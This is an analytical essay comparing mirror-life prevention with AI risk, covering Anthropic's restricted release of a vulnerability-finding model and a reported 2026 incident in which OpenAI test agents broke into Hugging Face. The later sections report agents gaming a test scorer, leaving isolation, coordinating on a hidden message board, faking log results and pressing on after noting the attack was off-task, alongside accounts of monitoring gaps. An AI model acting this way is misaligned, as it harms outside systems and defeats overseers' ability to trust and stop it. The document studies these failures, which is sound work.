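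**Drugs and vaccines.** Most antibiotics fit their targets by shape too. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), only a few existing ones are likely to work, and early computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggest the same. Companies could probably develop new antibiotics and vaccines, since chemists can make mirror versions of many drugs. But they would have to develop them quickly, make enough for the whole world and distribute them fairly, and the bacteria might become resistant. Drugs and vaccines would at best protect people and perhaps some farm animals.

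**Crops and ecosystems.** Plant breeders might engineer resistant crops, and scientists might release mirror phages to kill the bacteria. According to the technical report, quoted by Hanks in The Debrief, mirror phages could reduce the bacteria's maximum numbers but would have "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm. Nobody could treat every forest, river and field. WHO thinks it would probably be impossible to develop and deploy countermeasures for all the species at risk.

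**Containment.** Finally, the group considered keeping mirror bacteria safely in laboratories. Scientists could make them depend on a substance that doesn't exist in nature, so that escaped bacteria would starve. But the bacteria could evolve to live without it, and accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories. If each of 20 laboratories had a 0.2% chance of letting them escape in any year, the chance of at least one escape over 30 years would be about 70%. Somebody could also deliberately remove the safeguards, or repeat the work without them.

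Immune systems, phages, predators and most antibiotics all rely on molecules having the usual handedness, so a single change could defeat them together, much as falling house prices defeated the ratings, insurance and short-term loans that banks relied on. If the four protections were independent and each failed one time in ten, all four would fail together only once in 10,000 cases. New mirror drugs would not depend on the usual handedness, but the group judged them inadequate because nobody could use them widely enough.

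### Why a first failure would be hard to reverse

A release of mirror bacteria could be harder to reverse than the 2008 banking crisis, when banks could be rescued, or the damage to the ozone layer, which began to recover once factories stopped making CFCs. Mirror bacteria would reproduce on their own. If a treatment killed 99.9% of them in a region, ten doublings would restore their numbers. Animals could carry them to new places, and as they spread they would evolve into varieties that the first countermeasures would not work against. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. It infected only humans, and doctors had a good vaccine against it, whereas mirror bacteria might live in soil, water and many species at once.

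Knowledge would also be hard to take back. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, warns that once one viable organism existed, the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly. It concludes that the usual approach of watching a technology develop and then managing its harms "does not apply" to mirror life. In the formula *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, the defences do little to lower the chance of global spread (*g*) or the chance that people could not survive it (*e*), so most of the effort has to go into keeping the chance of a start (*c*) close to zero.

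Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so all of this is inference. Michael Kay, one of the group's biochemists, said there was not enough information for a definite estimate of the risk, according to IFLScience. The article says only that lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, cannot be ruled out. It argues that even a mirror bacterium with fewer hosts could do irreversible harm. The case for prevention therefore holds up if some of the estimates are wrong, but it would be much weaker if experiments showed that immune systems cope well with mirror bacteria.

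Adamala and colleagues also supported some work on resilience in case prevention fails. They suggested research into detecting mirror bacteria and into countermeasures, as long as researchers work openly and don't build mirror bacteria to do it. They expected such measures to give limited or local protection.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The article started the discussion its signatories had hoped for. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference in June 2025, Manchester hosted another that September, and the US National Academies held a workshop the same month. At a separate meeting, 96 experts signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. That meeting was at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Another conference took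 place in Singapore in September 2026.

International bodies mostly took the same view. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. According to United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded that mirror molecules carry little risk but self-replicating mirror life carries an extremely high one, and called for "red lines" and a global forum. In February 2026, WHO said that mirror life appeared to offer few benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition. That month, American and Chinese policy institutes said in a joint statement that nobody should ever create it.

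This agreement is somewhat less independent than it looks. The article's signatories have been organising meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The fund also requested the National Academies workshop and supports a policy group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Two of the group's four leaders signed the article, but the other two, the president of the European Research Council and a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, did not.

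Several American funders have promised not to pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has gone less far, listing mirror biology among topics that could be misused. Fady was disappointed that by February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium, even on work aimed directly at creating mirror life. He considered this a simple request. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe found that officials and scientists tended to trust self-regulation until her team took them through scenarios, such as a state pursuing a new weapon. Many then thought the existing rules inadequate.

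Almost everyone in the debate wants to keep useful mirror molecules legal. They last longer in the body than ordinary ones and are less likely to provoke an immune reaction, which could make them good drugs. It is harder to decide which research comes too close to creating a living mirror cell. The main dispute is over the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins. WHO reports that some scientists consider it a red line. Others want it because it would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture without any living cell. Fady would rather nobody made one, but he could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell.

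*Mirror Life* (2025), which compares the debate with earlier scientific shocks, argues for adaptive governance, in which the rules change as the science does, instead of outright bans. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, argued for a few narrow red lines rather than a sweeping global framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A narrow ban on creating mirror organisms could satisfy him. Adamala and colleagues also want regular reviews of the rules, so they disagree with advocates of adaptive governance mainly about whether creating mirror organisms should ever remain an option.

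In October 2026 Internazionale reported that synthetic biology was advancing fast, partly because of AI, and that mirror life might become possible earlier than people expected in 2024.

### How much the precedent is worth

As critics of prevention often ask, the biologists described how the harm would happen, explained why each defence that might stop it would fall short, and said what evidence would change their minds. People who want to align AI before anyone relies on it could make their case in the same way, by identifying the assumption behind each control on an AI agent. Testing depends on a system behaving the same way when nobody is testing it, and using one AI model to monitor another depends on the two not sharing a fault.

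Those assumptions would be harder to check for AI than for mirror bacteria. Biologists know which property would defeat the defences, and they can study it safely in single molecules. AI researchers can study today's models, but nobody knows which of their properties a far more capable system would keep.

Prevention is also much less of a burden for biologists than for people who develop or use AI. Chemists can already make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, so patients would lose few treatments. According to the article, probably nobody was still trying to create mirror bacteria, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use AI and companies compete to improve it. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standards, a ban on mirror life is extraordinary in one respect because it rests on harm that nobody has observed. But it would mainly restrict people trying to create the hazard, and legislatures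 could pass it in the normal way. Limits on AI models would also affect many people who had done nothing dangerous.

The promises have required little sacrifice so far, since nobody could have made a mirror bacterium anyway. They will matter more if the cost of making one falls from half a billion dollars to something a single laboratory can afford, as the cost of training AI models has fallen.

Creating a mirror bacterium would also be a single event that a law can forbid, even though scientists disagree about the steps leading up to it. A country that relies on AI a little more each year may never reach a comparable moment. Developers could agree not to build systems above some level of capability, but they would have to choose that level without knowing where the danger begins.

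## Claude Mythos Preview and the effort to patch first

Biologists can still ask their colleagues not to make mirror bacteria, because nobody has made any. But in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic already had a model with the capability it was worried about. Claude Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders instead of releasing it to the public, hoping they would repair the most important software before attackers had anything as good.

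The model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. War on the Rocks' *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* reports that the model could turn a known flaw into a working exploit 72.4% of the time, which earlier Anthropic models rarely managed. Its skill came from general training in coding and reasoning, not from specific security training, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, so any company that improved its models' programming might end up with the same capability.

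### The reasoning behind a limited release

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had described the idea in 2025. She called the adaptation window, the time before a new capability spreads widely, an "adaptation buffer". According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, she argued that society needs this time to build resilience against misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she was responding to people who want to stop AI from spreading because they fear it will soon help terrorists attack infrastructure or release biological weapons. She thought making good use of the window was more realistic and less authoritarian.

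Defenders have a window to patch first because matching a model costs less than being the first to build it. Bernardi and colleagues showed for GPT-3 that this cost falls quickly. The leading developer can close the window at once by releasing its model, but it cannot keep the window open after a rival has caught up and released one. A limited release therefore gives defenders, at most, the time it takes the nearest careless rival to catch up.

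Anthropic expected that time to be short. In June, it predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. It also admitted that it had no safeguards strong enough for a public release and knew of no other company that had them. Some independent developers accepted the restriction from the start, including Willison in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

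### Who received the model

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. In June the company added about 150 more from over 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare that the first group had barely covered.

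That brought the total to about 200 organisations. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. The gap is less serious than it looks because one software maker can send a patch to all its customers, and Anthropic chose many of its partners for that reason. It estimated that a major attack on most of the June partners could affect more than 100 million people. But a hospital that cannot install the patch does not benefit from its supplier's membership. War on the Rocks complained that everyone outside the project, including governments, had to wait.

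Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it added $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers. Only about 3% of the total was money that maintainers could spend on staff. Credits can pay for a model to draft a repair, but a person still needs time to check it.

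Access widened in stages. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with a filter that blocked security work useful to both attackers and defenders, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It also began to build Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into security products that hospitals and utilities already use. Customers of these products receive suggested repairs but cannot ask the model for an exploit. The US government went further for a time, issuing an export-control directive to suspend all access to both models, but approved customers had access to the newer Mythos 5.1 by October.

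On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme with three levels of access, described in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The first level covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. The second adds authorised practice attacks. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet applicants for the third level. Individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the first level but not the second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

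Anthropic tested these limits on another model, Claude Opus 5.5, by making five attempts at each of ten simulated multi-stage attacks. The filter stopped all 50 attempts by an ordinary user at the first request. A user with defensive access succeeded four times, and one with permission for practice attacks succeeded 34 times, about as often as with no filter. The results don't show how long the limits would hold against a skilled person trying to get around them.

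### Finding flaws faster than people could fix them

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the first update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds in its own systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

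Companies that own their code could repair it quickly. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a product based on a weaker public model, used it to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Repairs to open-source software were far slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the table shows what happened to the findings. The May figures come from Openwall (2026), a security mailing list that copied them from Anthropic's public dashboard. The November figures come from the running total on the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

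| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws repaired doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unrepaired flaws tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers repaired about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 150. Even if the reports had stopped in November, clearing the backlog at that rate would have taken nearly four years.

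The true backlog is probably smaller. Some maintainers repair a flaw without telling anyone, and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some may not describe real flaws. But the 5,087 include only what Anthropic had reported. By November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them.

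In May Anthropic put the average time to repair a serious flaw at two weeks. That average can be short even when few flaws are repaired, because it can only include repaired flaws. If maintainers repair three flaws in two weeks each and leave seven others untouched for months, the average is still two weeks. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had no capacity left, and some asked it to send its reports more slowly.

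Many reports also turned out to be wrong or trivial. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that only one of the first five flaws Mythos reported in it was a valid vulnerability, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). After Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects in October, the curl team received another 34 reports. It rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) shows that this figure includes flaws that had already been reported or that maintainers did not intend to fix, so even a correct finding can waste a volunteer's time.

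Across the whole project, confirmed flaws also far outnumbered released patches. Between April and July, the partners confirmed at least 129,000 flaws in their own systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that just over 9,300 patches had been released by early October, about 7% of all the flaws that the partners and Anthropic had confirmed. The figures come from only 33 reports, and the organisations sorted their findings in different ways, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes. Nonetheless, when Anthropic (2026) announced a programme for critical infrastructure on 8 October, it wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

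Most of these numbers come from a company that sells the model and was preparing to list its shares, but others saw the same surge. Epoch AI, a research group, found that in June the monthly number of serious flaws in the public CVE register, which gives each known software flaw an identifying number, was more than 3.5 times the previous record. In October Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in one monthly update, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Microsoft had fixed nearly 1,000 in September, about ten times the usual number, and credited AI for the increase.

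### What attackers did with the flaws

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found 442 CVE records that credited Anthropic by November. Attackers had exploited two of the flaws. One was in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and let anyone on the internet read a site's database. VulnCheck concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger and suspected a marketing campaign.

A successful defence would also produce a figure like two out of 442. Defenders found most of these flaws before they became public, and attackers have less use for a flaw that people are already repairing. Nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have found on their own, so it is unclear whether the danger was exaggerated or the defence worked. Attackers do try to use AI. Anthropic's *Security* page for 2026 lists a report on malicious operations using Claude that the company disrupted over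 eight months.

Attackers never use most flaws. Microsoft recorded more than 4,000 in the first ten months of 2026, and by late October the US government's list of flaws known to be in use by attackers included only 26 from Microsoft that year. The share of flaws repaired is a crude measure of safety, because a few unrepaired flaws can matter more than thousands of others. Attackers used to be selective partly because exploits were expensive, and AI is making them cheap. In mid-October OpenAI ran an unreleased model on Linux, the operating system of most of the world's servers. The model produced 948 working exploits for about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 each, and each could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. A well-known hacking contest used to pay $20,000 for one such exploit.

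Another Linux flaw shows that a fix can take weeks to reach users even when everyone acts responsibly. A researcher at Anthropic reported the flaw, and Claude wrote a program that used it to take over certain servers over the internet. Linux developers published a fix in mid-October. The companies that package Linux for customers had to adapt it, and on 31 October two of the largest, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their systems as vulnerable. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry in 2017, found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and saw someone scanning the internet, apparently for them. By 6 November Hackaday had seen no large-scale attacks.

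Flaws sometimes become public before a fix is ready. In October and November, details of serious flaws in PHP and Java, which run much of the web, leaked before the planned announcements. Oracle, which develops Java, released its fix the same afternoon the researchers went public, according to Hackaday. Users then had to replace Java everywhere they ran it, including in places the usual scanning tools would miss.

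### How long the window lasted

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models on hacking tasks. That would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November, counting from 7 April. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months, counted from June, gives December 2026 to June 2027. Together, the two estimates allow a window of four to fourteen months from 7 April, and six to nine seems a reasonable guess. The partners had a little longer, because many had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

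Both estimates are uncertain. The institute measured the lag on test tasks, and an attacker also needs computers to run the model and some idea of what to do after breaking in. On the other hand, Anthropic acknowledged in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the subtlest ones. The window for finding ordinary flaws had therefore closed before Glasswing began, and Anthropic mainly withheld the ability to find the hardest flaws and turn them into attacks.

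Another American company, OpenAI, caught up in about five months. On 1 September it declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own safety rules. Axios reported that OpenAI would give Astra's full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to loosen the limits for approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak. *Policy Pulse* objected that private access lists leave out independent researchers and volunteer maintainers, who do much of the repair work.

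OpenAI's decision to withhold its model too preserved defenders' time to patch, because attackers gain nothing from a model they can't use. But that time lasts only until the least careful company with such a model releases it. The companies' restrictions on who may use a model also don't protect anyone from an AI agent that attacks a system on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

If the institute's longer estimate was right, the window closed within days of Anthropic's November count, when maintainers had fixed one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had produced stronger models. Each may find flaws that its predecessor missed, which would open a new window before defenders have finished fixing the flaws from the last one.

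### Patching in hospitals, schools and utilities

Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government listed as being used by attackers. About 8% were still open after a year. Security rules for the North American power grid allow operators 35 days to assess a patch, and another 35 to install it or plan some other protection. The English hospitals that WannaCry disrupted had had 59 days to install the patch. Few schools must follow such rules, and many have nobody whose main job is security.

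These delays can use up most of a window. Suppose the window lasts 210 days (seven months). Anthropic reports a flaw on day 30, and the maintainer takes 90 days to release a patch, the time researchers customarily allow before publishing the details. Users then have 90 days to install it. If half of the remaining users do so every 55 days, 32% are still exposed when the window closes. This estimate is optimistic because in practice the last users take much longer.

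| Change | Users still exposed when the window closes |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| The maintainer writes the patch in 14 days | 12% |
| The window lasts 90 days longer | 10% |
| Half of the remaining users install the patch every 14 days | 1% |

In this example, installing patches faster helps far more than extending the restriction. The figures depend on the assumptions, but the reason applies generally. A faster maintainer or a longer restriction gives slow users extra time once, while faster installation lets every user make better use of whatever time there is.

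That is also the hardest part to change. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) argues that defenders are limited by how quickly an organisation can change what it runs, rather than by budget or access to models. Roman Stanek, the head of a software company, blamed money instead, telling Verdict's *Anthropic’s Mythos is exposing the cyber security problems* that old code and poorly maintained systems were solvable problems but "chronically underfunded". Each explanation is probably right for some organisations. A school may have no one to install an update, while a hospital with a good technical team may still have to wait for a scanner's maker to approve it. Microsoft bundles most of its fixes, so 1,400 fixes require fewer than 1,400 installations, but a bundle that changes more code is more likely to break something and needs more careful testing. AI that finds more flaws can therefore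 slow down the organisations that were already slowest to install fixes.

Anthropic's October programme sends engineers to the companies that defend power grids and water systems, and pairs them with established security firms, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026). This is closer to what such operators lack than another tool for finding flaws. But the programme started six months into a patching window that may have lasted only seven months.

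### What the restriction was worth

Narayanan and Kapoor can claim much of this as support. The capability spread to a second company within months, as they would expect, and defenders who owned their code used it well. The weak points were the ones they had complained about, such as unpaid maintainers and public services with little money for security. But the case also counts against releasing the most capable models openly. Almost all the flaws Mythos Preview found were still unrepaired in April. An open-weight release would have let anyone find them again, and the model could not have been recalled.

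People who favour prevention at the source can point out that a company held back a valuable product, and that attackers did not cause a catastrophe in the meantime. But Anthropic acted voluntarily, and its restraint did not bind anyone else. A binding agreement could have made the window longer, which in the example above would help about as much as faster maintainers, but people would still have had to install the patches.

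The case is less informative about misaligned AI, because Anthropic was guarding against malicious users. Defenders could also use Mythos Preview without trusting its goals, since someone could reproduce each flaw to see whether it was real, and in Claude Security a person must approve every repair. But this checking limits how quickly flaws can be fixed. Anthropic has already started to send most of its open-source reports without independent review, and its partners increasingly use the model to write the patches. With thousands of flaws waiting, maintainers will be tempted to let the same model find a flaw, write the repair and check it. The software would then be only as trustworthy as the model, and that dependence would have built up gradually, without anyone deciding on it in one step.

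## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to keep it from malicious users. Three months later, with no malicious user involved, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of their hacking skills, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face to find a way to pass. This is the best-documented case of misaligned AI causing harm outside its developer.

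### Cheating on a test

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment with some of its usual safeguards off to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an experimental model that the company never meant to release drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, played a smaller part.

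Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more often they tried methods that broke the rules.

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent testing organisations, study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board.

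Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They could have got full marks by submitting those flags. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, but the agents spent days looking for a way to fool the check they expected, and searched Hugging Face mostly for clues about how it worked.

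Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but on either account the agents were trying to get a test score.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a robot steals paperclips because its instructions left out something the user took for granted. OpenAI's instructions were clearer, since they told the agents to use only the specified flaw. The company blames the training instead. It reviewed the records and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating, for example by copying a hidden program they were supposed to recreate. Complex cheating of this kind became more common as training went on. Bengio and colleagues describe this fault, in which developers reward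 an imperfect stand-in for what they want.

As they worked, the agents wrote out their reasoning in text known as a chain of thought. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and most of those carried on. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. A few refused to take part. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

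At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their actions. About 7% of the records contained faked results, all apparently small trials. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found little sign that they tried to deceive people. This is less alarming than a system hiding from its developers, but this kind of behaviour still makes tests unreliable.

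The investigators acknowledge a weakness in these findings. The records were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

### Six weeks of warnings

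OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack. The dates below come from the company's own accounts and from the independent investigation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
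| 5 July | After an outage, a security team shuts the agents out of the service they had taken over |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
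| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

In its technical report, OpenAI says that the staff who investigated the June alert found that the agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. Eight days later, the leaders of the security response did not realise that the board existed or what it meant. Their team closed the routes the agents had used, and erased the messages only as a side effect of rebuilding the service. By 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

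The July response repaired the flaws that the agents had exploited, which would have made sense against a human intruder, but it did not address why the agents were looking for flaws. OpenAI gave them the same test again, including the impossible tasks, and most of the agents that then attacked Hugging Face ran a model trained while the first message board existed.

Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner. Its security team saw many simultaneous break-in attempts, some of them clumsy, and quickly realised that the attacker was not an ordinary human, according to *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, an article in the Finnish electronics magazine ETN. The day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

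By 19 July the agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and that day's alert was about this attack rather than the break-in at Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored online. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those logins after the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI therefore learned of the break-in nine days after it happened, and needed Hugging Face's help to confirm that its agents were responsible.

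OpenAI says that the software it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That software was not running on these tests. The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But an alert helps only if someone stops the test, and in June staff received an alert and let the test continue.

### What limited the harm

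The damage was fairly small. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

Downstream defences account for part of this. Hugging Face's ordinary protections slowed the agents by rejecting some of their connections as automated. The company later cancelled the stolen logins and got Modal, a cloud provider, to shut the agents out of a customer's application they had been using as a base. The agents changed a private copy of some code, but the change never reached a released product.

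Controls at the source did little until the attack was over. The isolation failed, and the repairs of 5 July delayed the agents by only a few days. The steps OpenAI took from 20 July ended the attack on its own systems. It stopped the test, shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July and locked away their parameters.

Training had left the agents with some restraint. One asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea because it would manipulate a real person. An agent that could have deleted Hugging Face's servers did not do so because of the ethical risk. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

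Much of the rest was luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the ones coordinating the attack. Hugging Face locked out the others a day later. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the first group unexpectedly. This cannot have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. The agents were also looking for information that would help with a test, and damaging Hugging Face would not have helped them get it. Agents whose goal required destruction or staying hidden could have done far more in the same two and a half days.

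Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf told the Slush technology conference in Helsinki that the safeguards on commercial AI models had blocked the company's analysis of the breach, ETN reports. The company tried several models before turning to an open one, which it could adapt and run on its own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that training models to refuse such work would handicap defenders.

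This is good evidence that defenders need strong tools before an attack begins, but weaker evidence for releasing the most capable models to everyone. A scheme for verified defenders, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI now run, could have met the same need if Hugging Face had been a member. Wolf himself said that the qualities that make open models useful to defenders can also help attackers.

### How long other incidents went unnoticed

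OpenAI's later investigation found that agents in training had misused Hugging Face accounts on 13 and 26 May, using logins that people had accidentally left on the internet. OpenAI made this public on 26 August and has no evidence that it was connected to the July attack.

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations, during wrongly configured tests that dated back to April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Given the April date, some of them may have gone unreported for three months or more.

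AI companies have often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, according to IBTimes UK. The state's complaint mentions the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites. It also describes access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has tested these claims.

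Public figures on escaped agents depend largely on what companies notice and choose to report, because nobody can count the agents from outside the way researchers counted the computers that Code Red infected. A victim that has not noticed an intrusion cannot repair the damage until someone tells it.

On 20 September an agent escaped during an OpenAI training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, the company detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If the complaint is right and this alert was in that class, staff took about four times as long as the policy allowed. Detection had improved from weeks to minutes for a kind of escape that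 OpenAI was by then looking for, but the company was slow to decide to stop the run.

### Pauses, monitoring and new training

The July attack led OpenAI to slow its own work. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post "Path to Astra". Also in August, Anthropic wrote in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

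Most of OpenAI's lasting changes restrict what a model can reach or increase how closely people watch it. The company now isolates test environments more strictly and requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. It is also working towards systems that automatically shut down a run in severe cases.

OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping safely, or for asking what to do. Other exercises teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. These measures come closest to prevention at the source, because they target what the model tries to do. They address the failures OpenAI saw in July, but the company accepts that future incidents may look different.

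OpenAI also tested the safeguards its customers already have. Models given ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the ExploitGym task. That reduction would have cut the 700 attackers to about seven. Seven agents might have achieved little without hundreds of others to share the work. But a single agent found the logins and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, so a low attack rate is not enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

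Operators of hazardous plants often have to write a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that an operation is safe enough to begin. An AI company could write one before a training run as well as before a release. Writing one before training matters because OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training, when there was no product to release. In a safety case for the July tests, OpenAI would have had to explain the message board and the internet access that staff had seen in May. OpenAI took a step toward this when it said it would gather more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run. But it judged that evidence itself, and it started the run two days after publishing the statement.

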